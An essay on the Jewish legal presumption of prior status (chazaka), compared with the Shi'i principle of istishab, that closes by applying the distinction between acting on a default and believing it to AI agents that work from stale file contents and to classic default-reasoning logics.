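Shimon Shkop came to a similar conclusion in *Sha'arei Yosher*. He compared the kinship chazaka with the assumption that nobody repays a loan before it is due, and thought that both establish what happened because they follow from how people usually behave. He could therefore hold that a presumption of prior status only directs conduct without contradicting Kiddushin 80a, which lets a court execute someone on the strength of accepted kinship.

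Courts rely on majority in murder trials too. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains that a killer was not liable to execution if the victim already had certain fatal internal defects. The blow might have destroyed the only sign of such a defect, so no examination could rule it out. The court convicted the killer anyway, because most people do not have one.

A child's clinging to a woman also seems to work as evidence that she is the mother, because it no longer proves this once there is another good explanation for it. A man comes back from abroad with children and says that they belong to one of his two wives (Kiddushin 79b). Even if they cling to her, he has to prove that they are hers. Rashi thought that the other wife had died, so the survivor might have brought up the dead wife's children. Maimonides required proof even when both wives were alive, and Meiri explained that children may attach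 themselves to whichever woman is better with them.

### Words and conduct

In Sefaria's *Shulchan Arukh, Even HaEzer 19*, Joseph Karo codified the rule that courts lash, strangle and stone on the strength of accepted kinship, without clear proof. For a couple from abroad who say they are married, he required the town to have known them as husband and wife for thirty days.

This leaves unclear whether the couple's word is enough or whether people must also see them live together as a married couple. Joseph Colon, known as the Maharik, considered the case of a woman whom people had believed for about two years to be betrothed to a man who had since left Judaism. He wrote that this belief was enough to forbid her to others, and would even be enough for lashes. For a death sentence he also required conduct, such as a couple living together as husband and wife or a child clinging to his mother.

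Colon's first reason was that courts have a duty to look for grounds to spare a defendant's life, and Rabbi Akiva said that nobody would ever have been executed if he had sat on the high court. His second was that Rabbi Yochanan listed lashes separately from stoning and burning, which Colon took as a sign that they require different things. This is weak evidence, because Rabbi Yochanan might simply have been listing the penalties in order.

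*Beit Shmuel*, a seventeenth-century commentary on Karo's code, pointed out that Maimonides puts all the penalties in one sentence and does not seem to distinguish between them. Among later authorities, Akiva Eger took this to mean that a spoken claim is enough even for execution, once the town has accepted it for thirty days, while Chaim of Volozhin required conduct even for lashes. In a Sefaria note on Maimonides' code, another scholar asks why the Talmud mentions that the boy clung to the woman if her statement that he was her son would have been enough. He leaves the question open, but it favours those who require conduct.

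The eighteenth-century responsa *Zikhron Yosef* applied the stricter view to a woman named Esther. Three months after her wedding, when she was already pregnant, a letter arrived saying that an earlier fiancé had betrothed her with a gold ring in front of two witnesses. She had told people the same thing, and they had believed it for more than two years. She now said that the ring had been a gift, and that she had made up the betrothal because she was afraid her fiancé would back out. *Zikhron Yosef* ruled that words without conduct never create a chazaka, however long people believe them, so she could retract her claim by explaining why she had made it.

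If accepted kinship is evidence, it makes sense to require conduct, because living as a family for years is harder to fake than a statement. But some of the requirements have other purposes. Joel Sirkis, a seventeenth-century Polish authority, thought that a couple's own word was enough to convict the two of them. He thought the thirty days were necessary only to convict another man who slept with the wife, because after that time he could not claim that he did not know she was married. The waiting period would then serve to establish that he was to blame, rather than that the couple were married.

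### A grandmother born in 1937

The question came up before the Netanya regional rabbinical court in case 1261695/1, decided in February 2021. A woman had asked the court to confirm that she was Jewish. Jewish status passes through the mother, so her case depended on whether her mother's mother, born in Ukraine in 1937, was the biological child of the Jewish couple who raised her.

Much of the evidence supported her. The family's documents recorded them as Jews, the grandmother spoke Yiddish, and wartime Red Cross records listed her with the couple. But her birth certificate was a replacement, issued in 1952 at the family's request. The 1937 register did not include her, and the 1938 register was lost. Her mother had given birth to her at 38 or 39, after about thirteen years of marriage, and the family said she had needed fertility treatment. The judges thought such treatment hardly ever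 worked in the 1930s.

One adviser, Ze'ev Reiz, recommended confirming her status. He argued that nobody would have taken in another child during a famine that killed 7.5 million people. Ariel Levin, who had investigated the case for the court, replied that the famine was in 1932 and 1933, several years before the birth. Another investigator, Alexander Dan, added that a childless couple might have wanted a child even in hard times.

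The Netanya court ruled that the chazaka from clinging did not help. Nobody could say what the neighbours had believed when the grandmother was a child. Even if witnesses had seen her cling to her mother, an adopted girl would have done the same. If adopted children cling as much as others do, clinging does not change the odds of adoption. The judges approved a test of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, but the applicant refused it, which they acknowledged was her right. They concluded that the doubt remained and that they could not confirm that the applicant was Jewish, but they did not rule that she was not.

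The judges also thought that the majority pointed the other way, because almost all the files in which a late birth had raised this suspicion turned out to involve adoption. But these were only the files that had come under suspicion, so they are weak evidence about late births in general. Israel Barenbaum, a rabbinical judge in Moscow whom Dan had consulted, allowed that most such births might not involve adoption, but he thought adoption common enough that the court had to check when it could.

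The duty to check depends on the kind of chazaka. Abraham Danzig, a Vilna authority who died in 1820, held that once someone has observed a state, people may rely on it without checking again. When they rely on an estimate of what usually happens, they should check if they easily can. For example, a buyer has to ask a slaughterer who is present whether he is qualified, although most slaughterers are. The claim about the grandmother's birth was such an estimate, since no one who saw the birth had come forward.

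The court in the Talmud's story knew less about the boy's birth than the Netanya judges knew about the grandmother's, yet it imposed a death sentence, while the Netanya judges would not issue a certificate. Both Avraham's account and the majority account can explain this. In Netanya there was a definite reason for doubt, which also set the grandmother's family apart from ordinary families, where the woman raising a child is nearly always the mother.

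### The forbidden fat

Accepted kinship may be good evidence, but courts also punish on support that would not be enough to prove the offence. The Torah forbids eating certain animal fats and permits others. Suppose one witness says that a piece is forbidden fat, and a man then eats it in front of two witnesses who have warned him. Maimonides ruled that the court lashes him. Kilav, a rabbinical judge in Jerusalem, sets out the explanation Aryeh Leib Heller gave in *Shev Shema'tata*. One witness is enough in ritual matters, so the fat was already forbidden before the question of punishment arose. The two later witnesses need only prove that the man ate it.

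If the man had eaten the fat before the one witness identified it, the court would not have lashed him. The fat and the witness's reliability are the same in either order, and only the fat's legal status when the man eats it differs. The ruling therefore fits the view that a rule can settle a doubt for legal purposes without adding to the evidence.

The order might also matter because it affects the man's guilt, since nobody could properly have warned him that this piece was forbidden until the witness spoke. Meiri, as Kilav reports, also appeals to guilt. A son who strikes the man everyone takes for his father has deliberately done what the law forbade him to do, since people must follow the majority in questions of prohibition. Meiri thought the Torah imposed the penalty for this, because otherwise no court could ever apply it.

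If that were the whole explanation, any rule of conduct could support a punishment, as long as the offender knew he was breaking it. That conflicts with a principle in Colon's responsum that doubt is enough to forbid something but not to impose lashes. Someone who eats doubtful meat may know he is breaking the rule to be strict in cases of doubt, but the court still does not lash him. So the witness's word must remove the doubt about the fat, at least for the court.

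Heller explained death sentences that depend on majorities in the same way. A girl whose father betroths her in childhood may turn out to have a form of infertility that would void the betrothal. Most girls do not, so she counts as betrothed from the start, and another man who later sleeps with her is liable to execution. The majority had settled her status before he committed any offence. In the dispute about the ox, by contrast, the question of what most buyers want arises only when the buyer demands his money back.

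Jacob Joshua Falk found a difficulty in another of Maimonides' rulings. A father who says that he has betrothed his daughter is believed, and she may not marry anyone else. But if she then sleeps with another man, the court does not execute her on her father's word, even though her status, like that of the fat, was settled before the offence. Akiva Eger answered that a status settled in this way can support lashes but not death.

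Chaim Ozer Grodzinski, a leading Lithuanian authority who died in 1940, distinguished instead between kinds of witness. In his view, the Torah gives one qualified witness's testimony about the fat the same force as that of two, but a father is a relative, so his word is only a limited kind of clarification and not testimony. Kilav objects that this does not fit Heller's explanation. If the court relies on the status being already settled, it should not matter who settled it, and courts execute couples who became known as married through their own statements. Kilav suggests that the law limits the father's credibility from the beginning, because matters of marriage normally require two witnesses.

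A ruling by the Tosafists seems to conflict more directly with Heller's account. In their case, one witness says that a woman's husband has died, and she remarries and then commits adultery. On Heller's account, she is legally the second man's wife, so a court could execute her. The Tosafists said that it could not, because her first husband might still have been alive when she remarried. Kilav explains that the rabbis accept such a witness only so that she can remarry. The first husband's heirs cannot claim his property on the witness's word, so his death was never settled for every purpose.

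Kilav concludes that timing matters less than what the rule is used to decide. The witness identifies the fat, and the punishment follows. A court may likewise use a majority to interpret testimony. If one witness dates an event to the second of the month and another to the third, the court assumes that one of them miscounted the length of the previous month, as most people might, and treats their testimony as consistent. The court makes this assumption only during the trial, so Heller's rule about timing does not easily explain it. Kilav's view does, because the assumption settles what the witnesses mean, while their testimony proves the offence.

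These arguments concern single witnesses, majorities and reputation, but courts that punish also need presumptions of prior status. A court that convicts a wife of adultery has to assume that her husband did not die or divorce her between the wedding and the offence, although nobody watched the whole time. If nothing has disturbed that presumption, the court has no more reason to hesitate than the judges in the story had about the boy. The case is harder if her husband had thrown her a divorce document and nobody saw where it landed. Under the presumption, she was already forbidden to other men before the offence, so Heller's explanation of the fat seems to allow a death sentence, but Eger's distinction between lashes and death would rule it out.

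## Is there a position between establishing a fact and directing action?

Heller's explanation of the forbidden fat fits neither of the usual descriptions of a legal rule for doubt. Once the witness has spoken, the law treats the question as closed, although he could have been wrong. Avraham thinks that a presumption of prior status similarly resolves the doubt in law but leaves the factual doubt open.

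Suppose a mikveh held enough water on Sunday and an impure man immerses in it on Friday. If the presumption establishes facts, it establishes that the mikveh still held enough water on Friday. If it only directs action, the man may behave as a pure man does. On Avraham's view, the man is legally pure, and a court can reason from his purity as it would from anyone else's, even though the amount of water in the mikveh on Friday remains unknown.

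### How much of the doubt closes

Avraham claims that neither Heller nor Shkop thought a presumption reveals what happened. In his reading, their dispute over the mother and daughter was about how far a presumption settles the doubt for legal purposes. Heller extended the ruling to every consequence of the unknown fact, while Shkop limited it to the status of the person or thing that has the presumption and to what depends on that status. Even Shkop's version does more than direct action, because it lets the presumption about a bath settle the purity of the man who immersed in it.

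Avraham's evidence is better for Shkop, who called presumptions a scriptural decree, than for Heller. Zanger reads Heller as giving physical presumptions the force of a clarification. Avraham also says all commentators agree that a presumption leaves the factual doubt unresolved, but this is too strong if Miller is right about Jacob of Lissa.

### Legal reasons

A rule that settles a doubt without evidence needs some other support. Avraham says this support comes from "legal reasons", which are reasons for treating a case in a certain way that give no information about what happened.

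He contrasts this with *migo*, an argument that gives courts a reason to believe a litigant's account of the facts. If the litigant could have won with a better lie, he is probably telling the truth, since a liar would have chosen the better lie.

The rule that a claimant must prove his case against the possessor is different. If two men claim the same coat and neither has evidence, the court leaves it with the one holding it, although his holding it may not show that he owns it. Rav Ashi thought the rule too obvious to need a verse (Bava Kamma 46b), so the Talmud uses the proposed verse, "Whoever has a legal claim shall approach them", to teach instead that a court hears the plaintiff first. Avraham infers that plain reasoning can support a rule even when the rule does not clarify the facts.

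The usual rule of strictness would not help in a dispute over a coat, because being strict with one man usually means being lenient with the other. The court could still divide the coat, so the rule that leaves it with the holder needs a reason. Avraham considers the explanation that this rule saves the court trouble, but finds it too technical to justify a rule without a verse. He thinks holding a thing is itself a good reason to leave it with the holder, much as buying it is a good reason to hand it over to the buyer. The rule may therefore belong more with the laws of acquisition than with the laws of evidence.

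This version of the rule has a practical consequence on the first day of Sukkot, when a person fulfils the commandment of taking a palm branch (*lulav*) only if the branch is his own. Avraham holds that someone who keeps a disputed lulav under the possessor rule may treat it as entirely his and use it for the commandment. He has then definitely fulfilled the commandment, even if the two claimants were equally likely to have owned the lulav before the dispute.

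Avraham groups presumption with monetary possession. In his account, a status stands unless there is a reason to change it, even if the chance that the old state still holds is only one half. Binyamin Kalmanzon's *Klalei Hatarat Sfekot*, a Hebrew essay on the rules for resolving doubts, also treats prior status and monetary possession together.

The comparison creates a difficulty for Avraham. A legal rule can make someone an owner, because ownership is a legal relation, and it can make a man pure, but it cannot add water to a bath. His account therefore fits status presumptions more easily than physical ones, although physical presumptions generally take precedence. Avraham could answer that a physical presumption settles only whether the bath is valid, which is also a legal status.

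### When the law itself is in doubt

The idea of resolution at the level of law can be tested on cases where the facts are known but the law is uncertain. An example is the betrothal that Ran and Trani discussed, in which the woman made the declaration instead of the man. The only doubt is whether this counts as a betrothal. A presumption would leave her free to marry someone else, but Alfasi required a divorce.

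In *Mishneh la-Melekh* (on the laws of skin disease, 2:1), Judah Rosanes refused to apply presumptions to doubts about the law, arguing that they cannot show what God taught Moses at Sinai. Akiva Eger also refused to do so. Their rule would give a simple answer to Ran's question about the woman. Avraham lists Heller's discussion of her case among the later treatments of doubts about the law.

One of Avraham's three explanations for the refusal is the concern that a court would answer the same legal question differently in a later case without a presumption.

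Another explanation relies on a Talmudic saying about scholarly disputes, "these and those are the words of the living God". If both opinions are true, there is no single unknown answer for a presumption to settle. This explanation is weaker, because the rest of the saying is that the law follows the school of Hillel. Courts need one ruling even when both opinions are true, and a presumption could in principle help them choose.

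The last explanation is that no settled state existed before the doubt. A question about the law of betrothal has been open since the Torah was given, so leaving things as they were means leaving the question open and applying the ordinary rules of doubt. This fits Avraham's theory of minimal change, but it depends on looking at the history of the law rather than the woman's. She was unmarried until the man gave her the gift, so her own history does include a settled state.

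Avraham thinks that the first two explanations assume that presumptions resolve doubts in law, so that da Silva could accept at most the last.

Presumptions about facts often do not reveal what happened, but Avraham argues that they do not need to, so Rosanes' question does not rule them out. The law only has to be able to treat the doubt as closed. A court can close the doubt about one thrown divorce document without affecting any other divorce, but it cannot settle the law of betrothal for one woman and leave it unsettled for everyone else.

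A simpler answer is that when the facts are in doubt, a court can rule that the woman is legally married without deciding where the document fell. If the doubt is about the law itself, the court has no separate question to leave undecided, so a presumption that settled the doubt would have to determine what the law is, which Rosanes said it could not do.

The refusal to apply presumptions to doubts about the law is therefore some evidence that presumptions do more than direct action. If a presumption were only an instruction to go on as before, people could follow it when they were unsure of the law, just as they can follow the rule of strictness. But the refusal doesn't count against the view that presumptions are evidence, because evidence can bear on a fact without bearing on the law, as a measurement of a bath is evidence only about its water.

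It is sometimes unclear which kind of doubt a case involves. In tractate Bava Batra (32b), a man holding a field shows a deed, then privately admits that it is forged but says he lost a real one. Rabbah believed him because he could have kept insisting that the deed was genuine, but Rav Yosef did not. The claimant is the earlier owner, so the presumption that the field is still his would return it to him. The Tosafists wrote that such a presumption can help when two witnesses contradict two others, but not when the doubt is about which rabbi's opinion is the law.

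A later commentary on Maimonides' code, on Sefaria, at first explains this by asking whether the law could change because of a presumption. It then objects that the real doubt is whether the claimant sold the field, which is a question of fact. The two rabbis disagreed only about how much the holder's argument proves. The commentator is puzzled that Eger treats the case similarly in his responsum. He instead explains that when two pairs of witnesses disagree, the court knows that the evidence is evenly balanced. Here the court does not know that, because Rabbah may have been right that the holder's argument is strong proof, so it leaves the field with the holder.

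On this account, a presumption is a tie-breaker that courts can use only when they know there is a tie. This explains the case of the field without mentioning Sinai. It is harder to extend to other cases, because people follow the presumption about a thrown document even though nobody knows that the document was equally likely to fall on either side.

### Certain and doubtful rulings

If a presumption resolves a doubt in law, it should produce a certain ruling (*din vadai*) and not a doubtful one (*din safek*). A certain ruling treats a piece of meat as permitted, while a doubtful ruling lets people eat it even though it is still possibly forbidden. YUTorah's *Derech haLimud* (2017), a Hebrew lecture, raises the question of certain or doubtful rulings separately for two kinds of chazaka, so the answer may differ by kind.

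The difference matters for punishment. Colon held that a doubt is enough to forbid something but not to impose lashes. A court could lash someone who ate meat after a warning if a presumption made the meat forbidden with certainty, but not if the meat was forbidden only because of doubt.

Whether presumptions give certain or doubtful rulings also matters for inheritance. When one claimant is certainly an heir and another only may be, the certain heir takes the property, because a doubt does not displace a certainty. Tomer Levi (2025), in *Ein Safek Motzi mi-Yedei Vadai*, traces this principle through cases of slaughter, marriage and inheritance. Suppose one claimant's standing as an heir rests on a presumption and the other's is unknown. The first could take everything if presumptions give certain rulings, but he has no such advantage if they give doubtful ones.

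Levi defines doubt as a state of uncertainty in which people need a decision but lack information. By that definition, a ruling based on a presumption supplies the decision but not the information. The doubt therefore remains if doubt is understood mainly as missing information, but is over if it is understood as the need for a decision. Part of the argument about certain rulings may come from this difference in meaning.

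A ruling can be certain without being a finding of fact. Suppose a piece of meat from an animal that died without proper slaughter is mixed up with nine permitted pieces, and nobody can tell them apart. Zanger explains that the majority changes the status of the forbidden piece itself, so it becomes like properly slaughtered meat, although God knows which piece it is. Everyone knows that the forbidden piece is one of the ten, so the court has not found that it is missing.

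Zanger uses this example to show what is special about majority, and does not claim that presumptions have the same power. The example shows only that Jewish law can settle a status without settling a fact. Hillel Treivish came close to saying that presumptions do this, though he ranked them below real certainty.

### Is it only a new name for a rule of conduct?

Someone could object that "resolved in law" means only that people should act as if the doubt were resolved. Avraham agrees that the presumption gives no information about the water in the bath. Calling the bather pure may then mean only that he can do what pure people do.

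The objection fails because the two descriptions can lead to different rulings. If a presumption only permits people to use a bath, it does not settle whether an impure man's immersion worked, and his own earlier status would keep him impure. If it legally resolves the doubt about the bath, he is pure. As Avraham presents them, Heller, Shkop and da Silva would all rule him pure, which is good evidence that presumptions do more than permit an action.

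The disputed lulav is another such case, because a rule that only barred others from taking it would leave the holder unsure whether he had fulfilled the commandment, while a rule that made it his would remove that doubt. It is weaker support because Avraham presents it as a consequence of his view of possession, and it concerns presumption only by analogy. The two descriptions also differ when the law is in doubt, since people who do not know the law can still follow an instruction to go on as before.

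A defender of the simpler view could add instructions to treat the bather as pure and to treat the food he touches as pure. This would produce the right rulings, but the defender would have to add an instruction for each legal consequence of the bath's validity. The list would then match what follows from treating the bath as valid.

Resolving a doubt in law also differs from establishing a fact. If the presumption establishes that the ritual bath was full, a person has some basis for swearing that it was, and one can also ask whether it was full on a day when nobody used it. If the presumption resolves only the legal doubt, he can swear at most that the bath was valid in law, and there is nothing to resolve for a day when its validity affected nobody.

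### Proceeding as if something were true

Edna Ullman-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983) gives a similar account of presumptions in secular law. She describes a presumption as a rule that, given one known fact, people should proceed as if another, unknown fact were true until they have sufficient reason to believe it is not. In the case of the bath, people know that it was full on Sunday and proceed as if it is full on Friday.

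This is a rule of conduct, but it specifies which proposition to act on. "You may use this bath" permits one kind of action, whereas "Proceed as if this bath is full" applies wherever it matters whether the bath is full, including to the man who has already used it. Erlanger's two versions of the rule about the thrown document differ in the same way.

More recent writers describe presumption in similar terms. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes presumptions in court as practical instructions for how to proceed until someone meets a particular burden of proof. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* defines a presumption as a status that attaches to a claim and shifts the burden of proof in a dialogue. Avraham's legal reason also places the burden of proof on whoever says that something has changed.

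The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance helps explain how people can proceed this way without deceiving themselves. For Cohen, a belief is a disposition to feel that something is true. People cannot choose their beliefs, and they hold them more or less strongly. Acceptance is voluntary and does not come in degrees. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the classic description of acceptance as taking a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action. A man can accept that the bath is full while thinking there is a 7% chance it is not.

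Cohen also held that acceptance, unlike belief, extends to whatever a person recognises as following from what he accepts. Suppose ten men immerse in ten different baths, each measured a week earlier and with a 1% daily chance of leaking below the minimum. Each bath is about 93% likely to be full, but the chance that all ten are full is 0.99^70, or about 49%. A person can believe that each bath is probably full and that at least one probably is not, but if he accepts that each is full, he has to accept that all ten are.

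Heller's reasoning about the mother and daughter resembles acceptance in this sense, because he in effect took as a premise that the unknown man was fit and applied it to both women. Shkop accepted only a premise about the mother's status, and nothing about the man follows from that in law.

The case of the two paths is harder to describe as acceptance. If a court accepted that the first man took the clean path, it would have to accept that the second took the impure one, yet it declares both pure when they ask separately. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* describes acceptance as practical and contextual, which would allow the court to use a different premise for each man's question. But it also argues that acceptance rests on belief. That may be true of a bath nobody has reason to worry about, but it does not fit the case of the thrown document, where people can follow the presumption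 without believing anything about where the document fell.

### Istishab in Shi'i law

Shi'i jurists have a closely related dispute about *istishab*, the presumption that an earlier state continues. Shiapedia's *Principle of Istishab and Its Types* gives the main source for this presumption, an eighth-century exchange between Imam al-Sadiq and a disciple called Zurarah. Zurarah asked about a man who was not sure whether he had slept, since sleep invalidates the washing that Muslims perform before prayer. The Imam answered that the man need not wash again until he is certain he slept, because "certainty is never broken by doubt".

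Jurists disagree about whether istishab is an indicator (*amara*) or a practical principle (*asl amali*). An indicator, such as a reliable person's report, gives grounds for thinking something is true. A practical principle tells people what to do when they have no such grounds. Iqra Online's *Introduction to Procedural Principles* describes the sole purpose of legal understanding as finding a "practical position". On that view, indicators and practical principles serve the same purpose, and jurists disagree about how istishab achieves it.

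In *Examining the practical principle or legal presumption of continuity*, Roozbahani, Arabian and Mousavi describe a test proposed by the nineteenth-century jurist Murtada Ansari. Istishab is an indicator if it rests on reason and the general likelihood that things continue, and a practical principle if it rests on reports such as Zurarah's. Ansari classed it as a practical principle. His test makes the rule's effect depend on its basis, whereas Avraham separates the two. In his view, the possessor rule rests on reason but still does not show who owns the coat.

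Aḥmadī and Imām write in *The Theory of Istiṣḥāb as being Amāra* (2011) that most theorists since Wahid Bihbahani, in the eighteenth century, have called istishab a practical principle. They argue that it is an indicator, because reason, the habits of sensible people and the reports suggest that it reveals something about the facts. If they are right, jurists can also rely on the logical and ordinary consequences of the continued state.

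Most Shi'i jurists reject such further inferences. Shiapedia gives the example of a locked house that contained enough water to stay pure on contact with something impure. Someone later finds a container of water there and wonders whether enough is left. It must be the same water, because nobody could have brought in any other. But that conclusion comes from reason, not law, so most jurists will not use istishab to rule that the container still holds enough.

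According to Roozbahani and colleagues, Ansari explains that God, as lawgiver, can attach legal effects to a doubtful state but does not legislate its natural or logical consequences. For example, a rule can require people to treat a missing boy as alive, so that his property remains his, but it cannot establish that he has grown a beard, even if he would have one by now if alive.

In the same account, istishab still does more than direct action. To some degree, it establishes the earlier state and treats what is doubtful as equivalent to what was known. The principle that a person is free of a duty until the duty is proven does neither. This is close to Avraham's position, because istishab treats the earlier state as continuing for legal purposes but does not support conclusions outside the law.

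The Shi'i rule would block Heller's argument about the unknown man, because no law makes him fit on the ground that the woman is fit. Shkop's view has a similar effect, because he does not let a presumption decide the underlying doubt for someone else's case. If istishab is an indicator, as Aḥmadī and Imām think, the corresponding argument would be allowed.

Shi'i jurists do accept a parallel to the inference from a bath to its bather. Someone washes an impure shirt in water that was once plentiful enough to purify it but may no longer be. If the water is presumed to be still plentiful, the shirt is pure, but the shirt could also be presumed to remain impure. Shiapedia explains that the presumption about the water prevails because it resolves the doubt about the shirt, whereas a presumption about the shirt would not resolve the doubt about the water. Heller gave the same reason for treating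 the bather's purity as a derived question.

Ruhollah Khomeini, who wrote on legal theory before he led Iran's revolution, limited istishab even for legal consequences. Roozbahani and colleagues give his example of Hasan, who was known to be upright but whom people now doubt. Istishab lets them go on praying behind him and accepting him as a witness. If he is accepted as a witness, his testimony can establish the date of the festival that ends Ramadan. Khomeini held that istishab does not establish this further consequence by itself, because Zurarah's report covers only the effects of what people were certain about, so the consequence needs its own legal basis.

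Jurists also disagree about why the consequences of an indicator count when those of istishab do not. *A Study of the Authoritativeness and Non-authoritativeness of Substantiating Principle (Asl-e Muthbit)* (2018) reports several explanations. Some scholars say that indicators reveal facts, while practical principles such as istishab do not. Others say that the texts authorising indicators are broader, or that sensible people who trust a source also trust what it implies. If the difference lies in the breadth of the texts, istishab could still be some evidence of fact, because a rule can bear on the facts even if the texts authorise it only for narrow use.

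A similar problem arises in explaining why indicators take priority over istishab. According to *Precedence of Amârât over Istishab*, contemporary scholars generally assume that istishab applies only when there is no indicator, but they disagree about why. Ansari thought that an indicator governs how people should understand the rule of istishab. Akhund Khurasani thought that a valid indicator leaves the rule nothing to apply to. Wasserman explained in the same way why majority prevails over presumption.

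Shi'i jurists debate a version of Rosanes' question. Ghazanfari, in *Reassessing the Application of Presumption of Continuity (Istiṣḥāb) in Legal Suspicion*, reports that they disagree about whether istishab applies when the doubt is about the law. Some opponents say that the texts behind istishab do not cover such doubts. Others say that two presumptions always conflict in these cases and cancel out. In a common form of that argument, one presumption is that a known ruling still applies, and the other is that God never extended it to the new situation, since there was once no ruling at all. Avraham's last explanation raises the same difficulty, because the woman was once in a settled state but the legal question was never settled.

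## What follows for AI systems that act on defaults?

Under both istishab and the presumption of prior status, people are to proceed as if an earlier state still held. Software often has to do the same, because a program can't keep watching everything it has read. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to open files and run commands. When it opens a file, the text goes into its context, the running record that the model receives at every step. If someone edits the file afterwards, the context still contains the old text. Unless the agent opens the file again, it is relying on the default that the file has not changed. A default is an assumption that stands until something shows otherwise.

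The cases the rabbis used to tell clarifications from rules of conduct also separate two ways an AI agent can use a default. The agent can treat it as a policy, which only guides the next step, or as a belief, which the agent reports and builds on. The rabbis' dispute does not decide how anyone should build software.

### A file that may have changed

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an online shop that ships an order free if its total reaches a threshold. An agent reads the shop's settings file, which sets the threshold at 100. Someone then lowers it to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no, although the right answer is now yes.

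An agent can use the default as a policy to take a reversible next step. It might draft a new checkout page in a separate copy of the project, using the threshold of 100, and discard the draft if the number turns out to be wrong. If the agent instead treats the default as a belief, it tells the user that the threshold is 100, saves this to its long-term memory, and passes it to other agents that have never opened the file. If it later rereads the file, its own context will contain the right number, but the user and the other agents will still have the old one.

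This distinction holds whether or not language models really have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that the standard of correctness for a belief is truth. A saved statement that the threshold is 100 fails that standard if the threshold is now 50, but the decision to draft the page before checking can still be sensible.

The rules of testimony suggest what the agent should tell the user. Like a witness who reports only the loan he saw, the agent can say that the threshold in the file was 100 at 10:02 and that it has not read the file since. To say this, it has to record the file's name and version and the time of reading along with the number. If the user needs the current threshold, the agent should reread the file before answering.

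The conclusion that an order of 60 does not ship free depends on the free-shipping threshold, as the bather's purity depends on the bath. The agent can use that conclusion, but it should record which reading of which file the conclusion rests on, so that a change to the file also reopens the question about the order. Another agent that never opened the file has no earlier reading to rely on, so it should receive the dated reading along with the conclusion. Shkop similarly would not let one person's presumption decide the same doubt for someone who had no presumption.

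Two agents can also reach conflicting conclusions. Suppose a second agent has read the shop's help page, which gives the threshold as 50, and the shop's software always keeps the page and the settings file in sync. At least one of the two readings must then be out of date. Each agent can keep drafting from its own reading, as each walker could act as ritually pure if he asked alone. But if they write one report together, it can't give both numbers as the current threshold. Their shared record should keep both readings with their times and mark the current threshold as unknown until one of them checks again.

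Some coding software already treats the default as a policy and attaches a check to it. The system described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) records when the agent read each file and, before any edit, compares that time with the file's last change. If the file has changed since the agent read it, with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, the system rejects the edit with a message to reread the file. The agent can therefore plan from the old text but can't use it to overwrite someone else's work. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also rejects an edit if the agent has read only part of the file. These checks apply only to edits, so they don't help a user who just asks what the threshold is.

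### How errors add up

If an agent's answer depends on ten independent defaults all being right, and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty defaults, it falls to about 36%.

Defaults about files are often not independent, since one update might replace all ten files at once. If the defaults only ever failed together, the chance that all ten were right would be 95%, the same as for each one alone. If no two ever failed at the same time, it would be 50%.

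The difference between policy and belief affects how much harm these errors do. If ten defaults each support a separate step that the agent can undo, it will have to redo half a step on average. If the agent combines all ten in one report, a single false default can spoil the whole report. Reopening five of the files just before writing would raise the chance that the whole report is correct to about 77%.

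### Two early treatments

Researchers worked on defaults long before language models existed. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) proposed a logic for drawing conclusions from incomplete information. A default rule lets the system draw a conclusion from something known, as long as nothing known conflicts with a stated condition. In the standard example, if Tweety is a bird and nothing known rules out that she flies, the system concludes that she flies. Learning that Tweety is an emu, and that emus don't fly, removes that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

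The known fact is that the settings file listed the threshold as 100 at 10:02. The system concludes that the file still lists it as 100 unless something known rules that out. Reiter wrote that such inferences are "best viewed as beliefs" that later observations may overturn. An extension, in logicians' terms, is a set of conclusions that the facts and defaults together support. Within an extension, a default conclusion looks the same as a known fact, so the system treats the number from 10:02 as if it were current.

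When a default fails, the system has to find everything it concluded from that default. Truth maintenance systems do this by recording how each conclusion was reached. Early ones marked every statement as either believed or not, and all the statements marked as believed at any one time had to be consistent. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

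In the shop example, his method labels the threshold of 100 with the assumption that the settings file is unchanged, and the threshold of 50 with the assumption that the help page is unchanged. An agent has drafted an announcement that uses both files, so its label contains both assumptions. When the system is given the rule that the two numbers must match, it records that the assumptions cannot both hold, and the announcement loses its support. Each number keeps its label and remains available under its own assumption, as does everything else that rests on only one of the two assumptions.

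De Kleer gives the same pattern in symbols. Assumption *A* leads to *b*, assumption *C* leads to *d*, and the two assumptions together lead to *e*. If *b* and *d* turn out to contradict each other, only *e* has to be withdrawn. He had earlier used explicit assumptions to find faults in electronic circuits, assuming separately that each component worked. When a measurement contradicted a prediction, the fault was narrowed to the components the prediction relied on.

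These labels are close to the record that a present-day agent needs to reason from a default without losing track of what it assumed. But they only show what depends on a default, so someone still has to decide whether the default is good enough for a particular use.

### The lottery paradox

The problem of joining defaults also arises when each one is almost certain. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who concludes that each ticket will lose, and then joins these conclusions, has concluded that no ticket will win, which is false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this paradox in 1961.

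Poole, in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, showed in 1989 that the same thing happens with defaults. He proved that no system can have all of these properties:

- It applies a default to a case whenever it knows nothing else about that case.
- If it reaches two conclusions, it also accepts them joined together.
- It can represent the knowledge that at least one of several things is true, and it allows any defaults that do not directly conflict.
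- It never concludes something that it knows to be false.

For example, suppose an agent has read 100 files, and a log shows that someone has since changed one of them but doesn't show which. If the agent applies the default to each file, it concludes that each one is unchanged. Together, these conclusions imply that no file has changed, which contradicts the log.

Each kind of system that Poole examined gave up one of the first three properties. Many probability-based systems do not combine their separate conclusions into a joint one, while some logical systems do not apply the default in such a case at all. In the case of the two paths, the rabbis applied the default to each man when the men asked separately, but did not apply it when they asked together. An agent could similarly plan from its old copy of any one file, but not report that all the files are unchanged.

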